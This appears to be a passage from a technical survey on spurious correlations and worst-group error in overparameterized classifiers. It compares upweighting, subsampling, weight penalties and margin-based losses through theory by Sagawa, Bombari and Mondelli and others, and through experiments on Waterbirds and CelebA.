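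In their synthetic data, a classifier must memorize fewer training points if it follows the spurious cue than if it follows the core cue. With the spurious cue, it must memorize the 300 minority points among the 3,000 training points. With the core cue, it must memorize about 476, because the core mean is noisy and the cue gives the wrong label for 15.9% of all points.

Subsampling keeps all 300 minority points and 300 of the majority points, for a total of 600, or 20% of the data. A model that follows the spurious rule must still memorize 300 points, but one that follows the core rule now has to memorize only about 95. The spurious rule now requires more memorization because subsampling removed most of the points it classified correctly, without giving any minority example more weight.

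These counts weight every memorized point equally, but a badly misclassified point needs a larger correction than one just across the boundary. Points on the right side may also need a small correction if their margin is below 1. A more exact comparison requires a model in which one can calculate the size of each correction.

### A linear model with explicit noise

Sagawa and colleagues proposed such a model. Each example has one core feature, one spurious feature and $N$ noise features:

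$$x_{\text{core}} \sim \mathcal N(y, \sigma_{\text{core}}^2), \qquad x_{\text{spu}} \sim \mathcal N(a, \sigma_{\text{spu}}^2), \qquad x_{\text{noise}} \sim \mathcal N\!\left(0,\ \tfrac{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}{N} I_N\right).$$

Adding noise features is analogous to widening the model. As $N$ grows, the squared length of each example's noise vector stays near $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$, while the noise vectors of different examples become almost perpendicular. With enough noise features, the classifier can change its score for one training point without affecting the others. The correction does not carry over to new points because their noise is different.

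To raise one point's margin by $r$, the classifier adds a multiple of that point's noise vector to its weights, at a cost of $r^2/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$ in squared norm. When $N$ is very large, finding the maximum-margin classifier therefore reduces to choosing two weights, $w_c$ for the core feature and $w_s$ for the spurious one, that minimize

$$w_c^2 + w_s^2 + \frac{1}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\!\big(0,\; 1 - y_i(w_c x_{\text{core},i} + w_s x_{\text{spu},i})\big)^2 .$$

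The sum is an ordinary classification loss on two features. The group weights no longer appear in it, so every training point counts equally. A very wide upweighted model trained to convergence therefore treats the two cues much as a narrow model without upweighting would.

The next table applies this formula to the synthetic data, with a core noise variance of 1 and a spurious feature treated as noiseless. The cost is the sum in the formula.

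| Training data | Rule | Points on the wrong side | Memorization cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,000 points | spurious feature only | 300 | 1,080 |
| | core feature only | 476 | 1,387 |
| | best combination | 211 | 673 |
| Subsampled to 600 | spurious feature only | 300 | 600 |
| | core feature only | 95 | 277 |

The exact calculation ranks the rules in the same order as the simple count. The best classifier for the full data gives the spurious feature about 1.2 times the weight of the core feature. It misclassifies 58% of new minority points, close to the plateau of around 55% that Sagawa and colleagues observed in their wide random-feature models. For the subsampled data, the best classifier gives the spurious feature zero weight, and its error is 15.9% in every group.

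Real wide models do worse than that 15.9% because 600 points are too few to learn the core direction exactly from hundreds of noisy inputs. But once the spurious cue no longer predicts the label in the training data, extra width can lower the error, as it does in double descent.

### The theorem and its conditions

Sagawa and colleagues proved a version of this argument for large but finite $N$. Take a core noise variance of 1. Their Theorem 1 then requires

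$$\frac{n_{\text{maj}}}{n} \ge \frac{2000}{2001}, \qquad n_{\text{min}} \ge 100, \qquad \sigma_{\text{spu}}^2 \le \frac{1}{16\ln(100\,n_{\text{maj}})}, \qquad \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2 \le \frac{n_{\text{maj}}}{600^2},$$

where $n_{\text{maj}}$ and $n_{\text{min}}$ are the numbers of majority and minority training points. With enough noise features, the maximum-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least 2/3, with high probability. With no noise features, upweighted logistic regression has a worst-group error below 1/4.

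Without noise features, logistic regression has only two features and far more points than parameters, so the points are not separable and the group weights still affect the fit. The weighted data behave like balanced data, in which the spurious feature is useless, and the error is about 16%.

The result for wide models rests on two bounds on the norm. A classifier that gives the spurious feature a weight of 1 and ignores the core feature fits nearly all majority points almost without memorizing. Each minority point has a margin of about −1 and needs a correction of 2, so

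$$\lVert w_{\text{use-spu}}\rVert^2 \approx 1 + \frac{4\,n_{\text{min}}}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}, \qquad\text{whereas}\qquad \lVert w_{\text{use-core}}\rVert^2 \gtrsim \frac{0.46\,n}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}$$

for any separating classifier that ignores the spurious feature. The constants here come from the two-feature formula, while Sagawa and colleagues prove bounds that grow in the same way. The left-hand cost grows with the size of the minority and the right-hand cost with the size of the whole training set.

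The rest of the proof extends this to classifiers that mix the two features:

1. The maximum-margin classifier has the smallest norm, so its norm is no larger than that of the spurious classifier above.
2. A small norm limits how many points it can have memorized. Since minority points are so rare, it must classify most of the majority without memorizing.
3. The core feature is too noisy to do that, so the spurious feature must have a large weight relative to the core feature.
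4. A new minority point gets no help from memorized noise. If the spurious weight is at least 1.43 times the core weight, at least two thirds of new minority points are misclassified.

The theorem's conditions are far from those in the experiments. It requires at least 100 minority points and a majority share of 2000/2001, which means at least 200,100 training points. The majority share is 95% on Waterbirds and 90% in the synthetic data. With 200,000 majority points, the spurious noise variance must be at most 0.0037, but it is 0.01 in the synthetic data. The theorem also does not specify how many noise features are enough.

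Most of this strictness seems to come from the proof technique. In the two-feature formula, which describes the limit of many noise features, a majority share of about 92.5% is enough for a worst-group error of 2/3. At a share of 2000/2001, the error is close to 100%. The theorem proves that wide models can fail in this way, but the more realistic thresholds come from calculation and experiment.

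Real features also differ from those in the linear model. A random ReLU feature of a Waterbirds image is not pure noise, and using it to memorize one image can affect the scores of similar ones. The argument assumes that the classifier can fit individual points more easily than it can represent the core cue accurately. Experiments are needed to test whether this holds for a trained network.

### What a weight penalty restores

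If weights stop mattering because the margins grow without limit, a penalty that keeps the margins small should bring back their effect. In the linear model, one can calculate by how much. Replace the logistic loss with the squared loss on margin shortfalls that appears in the two-feature formula, give example $i$ the weight $\omega_i$, and add a penalty $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$. For a point that falls short by $r$, the classifier can raise the margin by $t$ through memorization, at a price of $\lambda t^2/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$, and pay $\omega_i (r-t)^2$ for the rest. The cheapest choice of $t$ leaves a total cost of

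$$\frac{\omega_i\,\kappa}{\omega_i + \kappa}\; r^2, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\lambda}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2} .$$

The fraction is the effective weight of the example. As $\kappa$ tends to zero, the effective weight approaches $\kappa$, whatever the original weight $\omega_i$. When $\kappa$ is much larger than $\omega_i$, the effective weight is close to $\omega_i$. Upweighting works fully only when memorizing a point is penalized much more heavily than misclassifying it.

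The table applies this to the synthetic data, where each minority point has nine times the weight of a majority point. It omits the penalty on the core and spurious weights, which is small when $n$ is large compared with $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$.

| $\kappa$ | Effective weight of a minority point | Minority error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 1.0 | 58% | 7% |
| 1 | 1.8 | 44% | 7% |
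| 10 | 5.2 | 23% | 11% |
| 100 | 8.3 | 17% | 15% |

Sagawa and colleagues found this pattern when they varied the penalty at a width of 10,000. The rise in average error is the usual result of dropping a cue that helps on data with the original proportions, and a better penalty would not prevent it.

The formula also explains why a penalty did not help ordinary training. When the original weights are all equal, so are the effective weights, and the minority remains outnumbered nine to one at any penalty strength.

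*STaR-DRO* (2026), which gives more weight to groups with high losses in structured prediction tasks, also treats the penalty as part of the method. It recommends tuning weight decay, a close relative of the L2 penalty, for robustness. The useful range was roughly 0.05 to 0.15, and stronger values were often better when there were more groups or fewer examples in each. This range is specific to its models and optimizer, so the advice to tune weight decay is more useful than the numbers.

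### Changing the margins instead

Another way to make the groups count differently is to change the margin that each example must reach. Behnia, Wang and Thrampoulidis (2022), in *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized*, study the vector-scaling loss, which does this with a separate factor for each group:

$$\ell(z, g) = \omega_g \log\!\left(1 + e^{-\Delta_g z + \iota_g}\right).$$

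The weight $\omega_g$ and the shift $\iota_g$ both lose their effect in long training, because a fixed shift becomes negligible as $z$ grows. The factor $\Delta_g$ keeps its effect because it multiplies the margin. In the limit, an example from group $g$ needs a margin of at least $1/\Delta_g$ instead of 1. Behnia and colleagues recommend making $\Delta_g$ roughly proportional to group size. On the synthetic data, minority points would then need nine times the margin of majority points.

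Giving minority points a larger margin can approximately cancel the classifier's weight on the spurious direction. With very many features, the noise in different training points is almost perpendicular, and the smallest-norm classifier that gives point $i$ the margin $t_i$ is roughly proportional to $\sum_i t_i\, y_i x_i$. Every point contributes $t_i$ units to the core direction. A majority point also contributes $t_i$ units to the spurious direction, and a minority point contributes $-t_i$. If all the margins are 1, the spurious direction gets 2,700 − 300 = 2,400 units, compared with 3,000 for the core direction. Raising the margin of minority points to 9 reduces the spurious total to 2,700 − 9 × 300 = 0.

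Behnia and colleagues prove that, with suitable settings, the worst-group error becomes very small for any degree of imbalance, as long as the core signal is at least as strong as the spurious one and strong enough for the number of features. They also prove that additive shifts alone can leave a substantial error. Their proof requires the number of features to exceed a constant times $n^2 \log n$, a condition they believe is stricter than necessary. With $n = 3{,}000$ training points, $n^2$ alone is 9 million, so the guarantee does not cover random-feature models with 10,000 features.

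### When discarding data helps

The difficulty of memorizing examples explains why subsampling helps in one model, but the benefit is still odd under standard learning theory. The usual bounds cover the worst classifier that fits all the training data. Discarding data can only add to the classifiers that fit, so these bounds can only get worse. Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, instead studied the maximum-margin classifier, which training tends towards. Its boundary depends only on the outermost points of each class, so the effect of discarding data depends on how far the points spread as their number grows.

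Suppose there are 10,000 majority points around −3.5 and 100 minority points around +3.5 on a line, with normal noise of variance 1. The highest of 10,000 normal draws is typically about 3.85 above the mean, while the lowest of 100 is about 2.5 below it. The majority therefore reaches up to 0.35 and the minority down to 0.99, and the boundary falls halfway between them at 0.67. That boundary misclassifies 0.23% of new minority points. If we keep only 100 majority points, both classes spread equally far, the boundary is near zero, and this error falls to 0.02%.

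With uniform noise, by contrast, a large sample soon reaches the ends of the interval, and further points cannot go beyond them, so the boundary is close to the middle whatever the class sizes. Discarding data does not help, and Chaudhuri and colleagues show that it can do slightly worse, because fewer points mark the ends of the interval less precisely.

When the classes are equal in size but the groups within them are not, the boundary tilts towards the spurious cue instead of shifting. Suppose the majority and minority of a class are centred $2\psi$ apart along the spurious direction. If the majority's points reach further from their centre than the minority's by at least $2\psi$, plus a small allowance for chance, the minority lies inside the region the majority covers. No minority point then touches the boundary, so removing the minority would not change the classifier. For groups of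 10,000 and 100 with normal noise, the difference in reach is about 1.3, so the minority has no influence if $\psi$ is below about 0.65. Subsampling equalizes the reach of the two groups, so the minority influences the classifier again.

This theory shows when subsampling helps, but not that the benefit is large. In the grouped example, two features can separate the data only if the core signal is strong. With the class centres at ±4 in the core direction and $\psi = 0.65$, the tilted boundary misclassifies fewer than one minority point in 10,000. Wide models make large errors only with many noisy features, as in the argument about memorization.

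Chaudhuri and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on each dataset and compared ERM with refitting the last layer on subsampled data. To get closer to their low-dimensional theory, they repeated the comparison using only the first four principal components of the features, which together account for about 99% of the variance.

| Dataset | Features | Worst group: ERM | Worst group: subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|
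| Waterbirds | all 2,048 | 63% | 88% |
| Waterbirds | top four components | 66% | 89% |
| CelebA | all 2,048 | 36% | 83% |
| CelebA | top four components | 40% | 83% |

Subsampling helped just as much with four features as with 2,048. Histograms of the leading components also had long tails, unlike a uniform distribution. But the baseline was ERM without any balancing, so the experiment confirms that balancing helps but doesn't show that subsampling is better than upweighting. Upweighting might have done as well with only four features.

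With unlimited data, subsampling and upweighting give the same classifier. With limited data and a model too narrow to separate them, upweighting still affects the classifier and uses every example, while subsampling discards some, so upweighting should perform better.

### Choosing weights for a retrained last layer

Last-layer retraining often falls between the two extremes. It may have a few thousand examples and a similar number of features, which is too few examples for the classical theory to be accurate but enough that the points are not always separable. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied what the weights should be in this case. They fitted a linear classifier with squared loss to two classes with normally distributed features, centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$ with variance 1 in every direction. They analysed class weights but note that the same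 framework can accommodate group weights.

Let $d$ be the number of features, $n$ the number of retraining examples, $\delta = d/n$ their ratio, and $\pi_+$ and $\pi_-$ the shares of the rare and common classes. The classical weight for the rare class is $\pi_-/\pi_+$. Stromberg and colleagues derive the weight that gives both classes the same error when $d$ and $n$ are large and $\delta < 2\pi_+$:

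$$\tilde\rho = \frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} + \left(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} - 1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi_+ - \delta} = \frac{n_- - d/2}{n_+ - d/2},$$

where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of examples in the two classes. The second form, which follows from a little algebra, is easier to remember. Subtract half the number of features from the size of each class, then take the ratio. With 200 rare examples, 800 common ones and 200 features, the classical weight is 4 and the corrected one is (800 − 100)/(200 − 100) = 7.

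The correction reflects how far a fit with $d$ free weights can move towards its training examples, which totals $d$ over the whole set. At the weight that equalizes the errors, each class accounts for $d/2$ of this total. Examples in the rare class lose a larger share of their influence because the model has partly fitted their noise. If the rare class has $d/2$ examples or fewer, no finite weight can equalize the errors. Upweighting therefore gradually becomes less effective as the number of features grows, before the data become separable.

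Solving their equations for this example shows how much the correction matters. The table gives the error of the worse class when the class centres lie one or two noise standard deviations from the midpoint. Even the best possible linear classifier would have errors of 15.9% and 2.3% respectively.

| Method | One standard deviation | Two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 48.1% | 9.4% |
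| Classical weight, 4 | 27.0% | 5.7% |
| Corrected weight, 7 | 23.5% | 5.5% |
| Subsampling to 400 examples | 28.2% | 9.1% |

The corrected weight helps noticeably when the classes overlap a lot and hardly at all when they are further apart. Subsampling does worse than either set of weights because it leaves two and a half times as many features per example. The opposite holds for separable data, where subsampling does better because the weights have no effect.

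A larger weight can also hurt, because it makes the fit depend more on a few examples. With a rare class of 10%, 0.15 features per example and centres two standard deviations from the midpoint, the corrected weight of 33 gives an error of 7.3%, compared with 6.6% for the classical weight of 9. Stromberg and colleagues prove that the corrected weight is best if more weight always lowers the error of the rare class, but that assumption fails here. In an appendix, they acknowledge that the weight can overcorrect when the classes are far apart.

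They tested the formula on two image tasks: telling straight hair from other hair on CelebA, where the rare class made up 21% of the data, and telling aeroplanes from trucks on CIFAR-10, where it made up 9%. They trained a ResNet-34 on each task and refitted its last layer on random subsets of held-out images, repeating each refit ten times.

With 512 features and as few as 20 images, the formula would have no solution. Stromberg and colleagues therefore replaced $d$ with an effective number of features, the number of principal components needed to explain 99% of the variance. This was 3 on CelebA and 2 on CIFAR-10. For 20 images, the corrected weights were about 5.3 instead of 3.8 on CelebA, and 21.5 instead of 10.1 on CIFAR-10. On both tasks, these weights brought the errors of the two classes closer together and lowered the larger one. With 1,000 CelebA images, the correction is negligible,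 but the classical weight was still not the best, perhaps because the held-out images differed slightly from the test images.

A harder pair, deer and horses, needed 9 components. With 20 images, the formula has no solution for this pair, and the errors of the two classes remained unequal at every weight up to 60. Such small samples contain only a few rare images, one or two for aeroplanes, so individual results are noisy. The best weight rose as the number of images fell, which is more persuasive than any single result.

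The size of the correction depends on how one counts the features. The CelebA validation set has 182 blond men. If all 2,048 of a ResNet-50's features count, half is 1,024, which exceeds 182 and would suggest that no weight could balance a refit on that set. If only the four components that Chaudhuri and colleagues used count, half is 2, and the correction would be about 1%. Counting components by variance is risky when the core cue accounts for little of the variance, because it may leave out the components the classifier needs. It is safer to start from the classical weight, try larger weights when the rarest group is small, and compare the results on held-out data.

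## Testing the width results in exact theory and in trained networks

The memorization argument explains why a wide model can rely on the spurious cue, but its calculations replace the random layer with features of pure noise. Bombari and Mondelli (2025) analysed the random layer itself in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* and derived a formula for how much a very wide model relies on the spurious part of its input.

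### Measuring reliance by swapping the core cue

Bombari and Mondelli divide each input into a core part and a spurious part with $d$ values each. The label $y$ is a number that depends only on the core part. To measure reliance on the spurious part, they replace the core part with one from an unrelated example, written $\tilde x_{\text{core}}$, and compute the covariance between the model's new output and the old label:

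$$\mathcal C = \text{Cov}\big(f(\tilde x_{\text{core}},\, x_{\text{spu}}),\; y\big).$$

Suppose someone cuts the boat out of a photograph, pastes in a randomly chosen object, and keeps the label "boat". If such images still get higher boat scores than other images, the background must be responsible. $\mathcal C$ is zero for a model that ignores the background.

Linear regression without a penalty also has $\mathcal C = 0$ on average, provided there are more examples than inputs. The labels in this theory are a weighted sum of the core values plus noise, so the regression recovers those weights, and its weights on the spurious values differ from zero only by chance. In the earlier least-squares example, the background received most of the weight because the bird measure was noisy. Here the model's core inputs have no noise, so the theory excludes that cause of reliance on spurious values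 and isolates another, the penalty.

A squared penalty favours spreading weight over correlated features, since splitting a weight between two near-copies of a feature halves the sum of squares. Suppose each spurious value has a correlation of $\rho$ with one core value and none with the others. The general formula then simplifies to

$$w_{\text{core}} = \frac{1+\tau-\rho^2}{(1+\tau)^2-\rho^2}, \qquad w_{\text{spu}} = \frac{\rho\,\tau}{(1+\tau)^2-\rho^2}, \qquad \mathcal C = \rho\, w_{\text{spu}} .$$

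Both weights are fractions of the true weight on the core value, and the squares of the true weights sum to 1. The effective penalty $\tau$ is somewhat larger than the actual penalty $\lambda$ because the data are limited. For $\rho = 0.9$ the formulas give:

| Effective penalty $\tau$ | Core weight | Spurious weight | Ratio | $\mathcal C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
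| 0.045 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.07 |

As the penalty grows, the covariance $\mathcal C$ rises and then falls, but the ratio of the weights keeps rising. A very strong penalty lowers $\mathcal C$ only because it shrinks all the scores. A classifier uses only the sign of the score, so the ratio is the better guide. A low $\mathcal C$ under a strong penalty is not evidence that the classifier relies less on the spurious feature.

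Tuning the penalty on ordinary test data does not prevent this. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, with enough examples per input, the penalty with the lowest test loss lies in the range where $\mathcal C$ is positive and still rising. The spurious values help on ordinary test data because they carry information about the core values that a penalized fit has not fully used.

Bombari and Mondelli study ERM, which doesn't use group weights, so their result is compatible with the finding that a strong penalty lowers worst-group error in wide upweighted models. In those models, the penalty restores the effect of the group weights.

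### The penalty that a random layer adds

Their main theorem concerns random-feature models fitted by least squares with a penalty $\lambda$. It shows that when the width $m$ is very large, the model's predictions approach those of linear regression on the original inputs with a different penalty:

$$\tilde\lambda = \frac{2d}{n}\cdot\frac{\tilde\mu^2}{\mu_1^2} \;+\; \frac{2d}{\mu_1^2\, m}\,\lambda .$$

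Here $2d$ is the number of inputs and $n$ is the number of training examples. The other two quantities describe the activation, the function that the random layer applies to each weighted sum (ReLU in the Waterbirds sweep). For a normally distributed input $g$ with variance 1, the activation's output is the sum of a linear term $\mu_1 g$, which has variance $\mu_1^2$, and a remainder uncorrelated with that term, which has variance $\tilde\mu^2$.

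The first term comes from the remainder. In a very wide layer, the remainder hardly affects the similarity between different examples, but it adds a constant to each example's similarity with itself. The classifier can then adjust its score for one training example without affecting the others, much as it can with the noise features in the linear model of Sagawa and colleagues. Adding this constant has the same effect as adding a squared penalty to linear regression.

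The second term is the explicit penalty, which weakens in proportion to the width.

Bombari and Mondelli's example has $d = 400$, $n = 2{,}000$ and the activation tanh, an S-shaped function. The variance of tanh is about 0.394, of which the line accounts for 0.367 and the remainder for 0.027. With no explicit penalty,

$$\tilde\lambda = \frac{800}{2{,}000} \times \frac{0.027}{0.367} \approx 0.4 \times 0.075 = 0.03 .$$

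Bombari and Mondelli round the ratio up to 0.1, which would give 0.04, and report a result of about 0.05. If we add an explicit penalty of $\lambda = 1$, the second term is about 0.11 at a width of 20,000 and 0.011 at 200,000.

To see how much reliance a penalty of 0.03 causes, suppose again that the core and spurious values have correlation 0.9. The effective penalty then solves

$$1 - \frac{\tilde\lambda}{\tau} = \frac{d}{n}\left(\frac{1+\rho}{1+\rho+\tau} + \frac{1-\rho}{1-\rho+\tau}\right),$$

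which gives $\tau \approx 0.045$, the second row of the table. The spurious weight is about 17% of the core weight, and $\mathcal C$ is 0.13, compared with 0.81 for the best predictor that uses only the spurious values.

Without an explicit penalty, the formula for $\tilde\lambda$ does not contain $m$, so once the model is wide enough for the theorem to apply, widening it further does not change its reliance on the spurious cue. More training examples reduce that reliance, because $\tilde\lambda$ is proportional to $1/n$. An activation closer to a straight line also reduces it. In one experiment, Bombari and Mondelli used an activation whose nonlinear part had 1% of the variance of its linear part, and $\mathcal C$ was close to zero, whereas with tanh it was clearly positive.

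The theorem is about ERM, but it should also hold for upweighting when there is no explicit penalty. A model this wide fits every training label exactly, and gradient descent from zero converges to the exact fit with the smallest norm, with or without group weights.

The theorem has several limits:

- It assumes squared loss, while the Waterbirds sweep used logistic loss.
- The activation must be odd, meaning that reversing the sign of its input reverses the sign of its output. This excludes ReLU. Bombari and Mondelli expect the result to extend to other activations. If the formula held for ReLU, whose ratio is about 0.36, the added penalty in the example would be 0.15, about five times that of tanh.
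- The width must grow faster than $n \log^4 n$, which is about 6.7 million for 2,000 examples. The Waterbirds sweep stopped at 10,000 features for 4,795 images.
- The proven error bound shrinks very slowly. Even if its unspecified constant were 1, it would fall below 1 only at around $d = 10^{20}$.

The evidence that the theory describes models of ordinary size therefore comes from experiments. Two-layer ReLU networks had all their weights trained on coloured digits and on photographs of boats and trucks. Unlike linear regression, they kept a clearly positive $\mathcal C$ with almost no penalty, as the theory predicts for random features. The flat worst-group error of ERM in the Waterbirds sweep is also consistent with the theory, although most of that sweep used widths far below those the theorem covers.

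### Theories with two groups

The covariance measures reliance on the spurious cue across all examples. Two other theories predict the error of a minority group directly, and their results about width seem to conflict.

Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, fitted random-feature models by ERM to two groups whose inputs have the same distribution but whose labels follow different rules:

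$$y = \beta_0^\top x + \text{noise (minority)}, \qquad y = \beta_1^\top x + \text{noise (majority)} .$$

They conclude that overparameterization always lowers the minority group's error in this setting. They also show that subsampling lowers this error in overparameterized models.

Even after such an improvement, the model can still predict poorly for the minority. In one of the paper's settings, the majority makes up 80% of the data, and the majority's rule $\beta_1$ and the minority's rule $\beta_0$ are exact opposites when their coefficients have equal size. In that case, the best single linear rule with unlimited data is $0.8\beta_1 + 0.2\beta_0 = -0.6\beta_0$. Its squared error on the minority is 2.56 times that of predicting zero for everybody.

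The setting also contains no spurious cue. Inputs do not indicate their group, so no model can rely on a feature that works for only one group. The result therefore does not contradict the finding that width does harm when such a feature exists.

Maity and colleagues first analysed plain linear regression, where overparameterization increased the minority's error if the labels had little noise. This did not match experiments with neural networks, so they turned to random features. Since they chose the random-feature model partly for its agreement with those experiments, that agreement is weak evidence for it.

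*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) also allows the groups to differ in their inputs. Group $s$ has normally distributed inputs with covariance $\Sigma_s$, and each group has its own true weights and level of label noise. The model is linear regression on $m$ random weighted sums of the $d$ inputs, with no ReLU or other activation, so $m$ sets the model's size.

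They compare one model trained on both groups with two models trained separately. Let $R_s(\hat f)$ be the joint model's expected squared error on group $s$, and $R_s(\hat f_s)$ that of the model trained on group $s$ alone. Bias amplification is the ratio

$$\text{ADD} = \frac{|R_2(\hat f) - R_1(\hat f)|}{|R_2(\hat f_2) - R_1(\hat f_1)|},$$

and a value above 1 means that joint training widens the gap between the groups. For example, if the separate models have errors of 0.30 and 0.32 and the joint model has errors of 0.10 and 0.16, the gap grows from 0.02 to 0.06 and the ratio is 3. Both groups are nevertheless better off with the joint model, so the ratio should be read alongside the errors themselves.

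Amplification can occur even when the groups are the same size and there is no spurious cue. With more inputs than training examples, the ratio levels off above 1 as the model grows. In overparameterized models, a stronger penalty or shorter training generally brings the ratio back towards 1.

To study minority error, Subramonian and colleagues divided the inputs into core features, which vary in both groups, and extraneous ones, which vary only in the minority. A joint model can learn how to weight the extraneous features only from minority examples. They found that:

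- the minority's error peaks at certain widths, and these peaks move towards $m = n$ as the number of inputs per example rises;
- a smaller share of core features produces more widths at which the error peaks, and a larger variance in the extraneous features makes the peaks steeper;
- beyond the peaks, the error levels off at a value that is generally highest when the numbers of inputs and examples are similar;
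- if few of the features are core features, the minority's error can level off above the majority's, leaving a gap that a larger model does not close.

The extraneous features vary independently of the core ones, so they represent a poorly sampled group better than a misleading background. Subramonian and colleagues also use "overparameterized" differently, for any model with more random sums than training examples. Without an activation function, those sums contain no more independent information than the $d$ inputs. If $d$ is smaller than the number of training examples $n$, the model cannot fit noisy labels exactly at any width, so it never reaches the state in which memorization caused the harm on Waterbirds.

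The two theories therefore address different questions, and neither reproduces the results of the Waterbirds sweep. Together they show that the effect of width on a minority group depends on how the groups differ.

### Wider and deeper trained networks

Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-10s (small image networks) with widths from 1 to 96 on CelebA to test whether increasing width still does harm when the features change with it. The table compares the results of upweighting, subsampling and ERM.

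| Training | Network | Worst-group error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upweighting | width 1 | 25.6% | 11.3% |
| Upweighting | wide enough to fit every image | above 60% | below 11.3% |
| Subsampling | wide enough to fit every image | 15.1% | 11.1% |
| ERM | width 96 | above 50% | 4.6% |

The narrowest upweighted network misclassified 12.4% of its worst training group, but it did far better on new images of its worst group than the wide networks that made no training errors. Random features on Waterbirds showed the same pattern, with a smaller difference.

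If the worst group in each case is blond men, who have 180 test images, the standard errors are between 2.5 and 4 points. The rise from 25.6% to above 60% is far too large to be due to chance. The subsampled network's 10.5-point advantage over the narrow one is less certain, because it is only about two and a half standard errors.

A stronger penalty lowered the worst-group error of the wide upweighted networks, but the best result still came from a narrow one. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty, because the strongly penalized networks trained stably only at a learning rate 100 times lower, so they also took much smaller steps over the same 50 passes through the data.

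Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) seemed to reach the opposite conclusion in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*. They varied the depth and width of three families of image networks and of BERT, with pretrained or random starting weights, and trained each network until it fitted or nearly fitted the training set. Larger networks never did worse on the worst group. Among pretrained networks, larger ones did better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, a 152-layer ResNet had a worst-group error about 18% lower than an 18-layer ResNet. Size made little difference on CelebA.

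All of these networks were trained with ERM. Pham and colleagues also repeated Sagawa and colleagues' two width sweeps with ERM instead of upweighting. On Waterbirds, worst-group error fell at first and then stayed at around 50% beyond 1,000 random features. On CelebA, it fell slightly and also levelled off near 50%. Sagawa and colleagues had found much the same result with ERM.

Saying that larger models do "not hurt" is a weak recommendation when ERM's worst-group accuracy is already so low. Pham and colleagues report 39.5% for their own ERM training on Waterbirds, compared with a published 84.6% for group DRO. They recommend larger pretrained models only for people without group labels, and group DRO for everyone else.

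The improvement with size probably came from better features. Larger networks trained from random weights did no better than smaller ones, so extra capacity alone did not help. Larger networks also learn better features during pretraining, and Izmailov and colleagues found that the core cue was easier to decode from more accurate networks. A random-feature sweep keeps the feature extractor fixed, so it excludes this benefit.

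### Correcting a large network after training

Menon and colleagues tested two corrections that leave the features of an ERM network unchanged. In the first, they refit the last layer on subsampled data. In the second, they kept the whole network fixed and used a different decision threshold for each value of the spurious cue.

The two-number example shows how the thresholds work. With the score $b + 3s$ and a single threshold of zero, both minority groups are on the wrong side:

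| Group | Score | Threshold of 0 | Threshold of 3 on water, −3 on land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird, water | 4 | waterbird | waterbird |
| Landbird, water | 2 | waterbird | landbird |
| Waterbird, land | −2 | landbird | waterbird |
| Landbird, land | −4 | landbird | landbird |

Separate thresholds for water and land classify every group correctly. Subtracting 3 from the score on water and −3 on land cancels the background term and leaves $b$, so the correction has the same effect as a new last layer that ignores $s$. Menon and colleagues saw such consistent shifts between groups in the scores of real networks, and chose the thresholds on validation data.

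The drawback is that one has to know the spurious cue for every new input. For Waterbirds, this means identifying the background before classifying the bird, and for CelebA, knowing each person's gender. Refitting the last layer requires this information only for the retraining set.

With these corrections, making the network larger could improve worst-group error as well as average error. Menon and colleagues rightly limit this claim to "certain settings", since neither correction can help if the features lack the core cue.

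### Where the experiments disagree

Most of the apparent conflict disappears once the experiments are sorted by how they treated the groups:

| Experiment | Treatment of the groups | Effect of a larger model on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | upweighting | harmful |
| Sagawa and colleagues | subsampling | helpful |
| Sagawa and colleagues | none (ERM) | poor at every size |
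| Pham and colleagues, random starting weights | none (ERM) | little change |
| Pham and colleagues, pretrained | none (ERM) | helpful on Waterbirds and MultiNLI |
| Menon and colleagues | ERM, then a correction | can be helpful |

Widening the model does harm only with upweighting, where the narrower models start out much better than ERM. As the model widens, the group weights lose their effect and its performance falls to about the level ERM had at all widths.

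*The Group Robustness is in the Details* describes the sweeps of Sagawa and colleagues as ERM on ResNet-18s, but the harmful trend came from ResNet-10s and random-feature models trained with an upweighted objective.

That paper's results come closest to a real disagreement. After fine-tuning pretrained networks of different sizes, it concludes that larger ones generally do better on the worst group, but only with the right kind of class balancing. The networks were trained to completion, so early stopping does not explain the benefit. Yet the collapse it reported in worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments also occurred with upweighting by class, probably because the networks overfitted the minority examples within the smaller class. This agrees with Sagawa and colleagues about the danger of upweighting.

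It is not yet known whether a large pretrained network would still lose the benefit of group weights. Comparing the two papers cannot settle this because they differ in pretraining, architecture and whether they balanced classes or groups. A direct test would fine-tune pretrained networks of several sizes with group upweighting and with group subsampling, keeping the training procedure the same.

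### What random features leave out

Training a random-feature model changes the weight on each feature but not the features themselves. Subramonian and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Yehudai and Shamir that such a model often cannot learn even a single ReLU unit.

This is partly because a ReLU unit responds to one direction in its input, and random directions are rarely close to the right one. In 512 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and any given one is typically about 0.04, where 1 means perfect alignment. Even the best of 10,000 random directions typically reaches only about 0.17. A trained network can learn the right direction for a unit, but a random-feature model has to approximate that unit by combining thousands of badly aligned ones.

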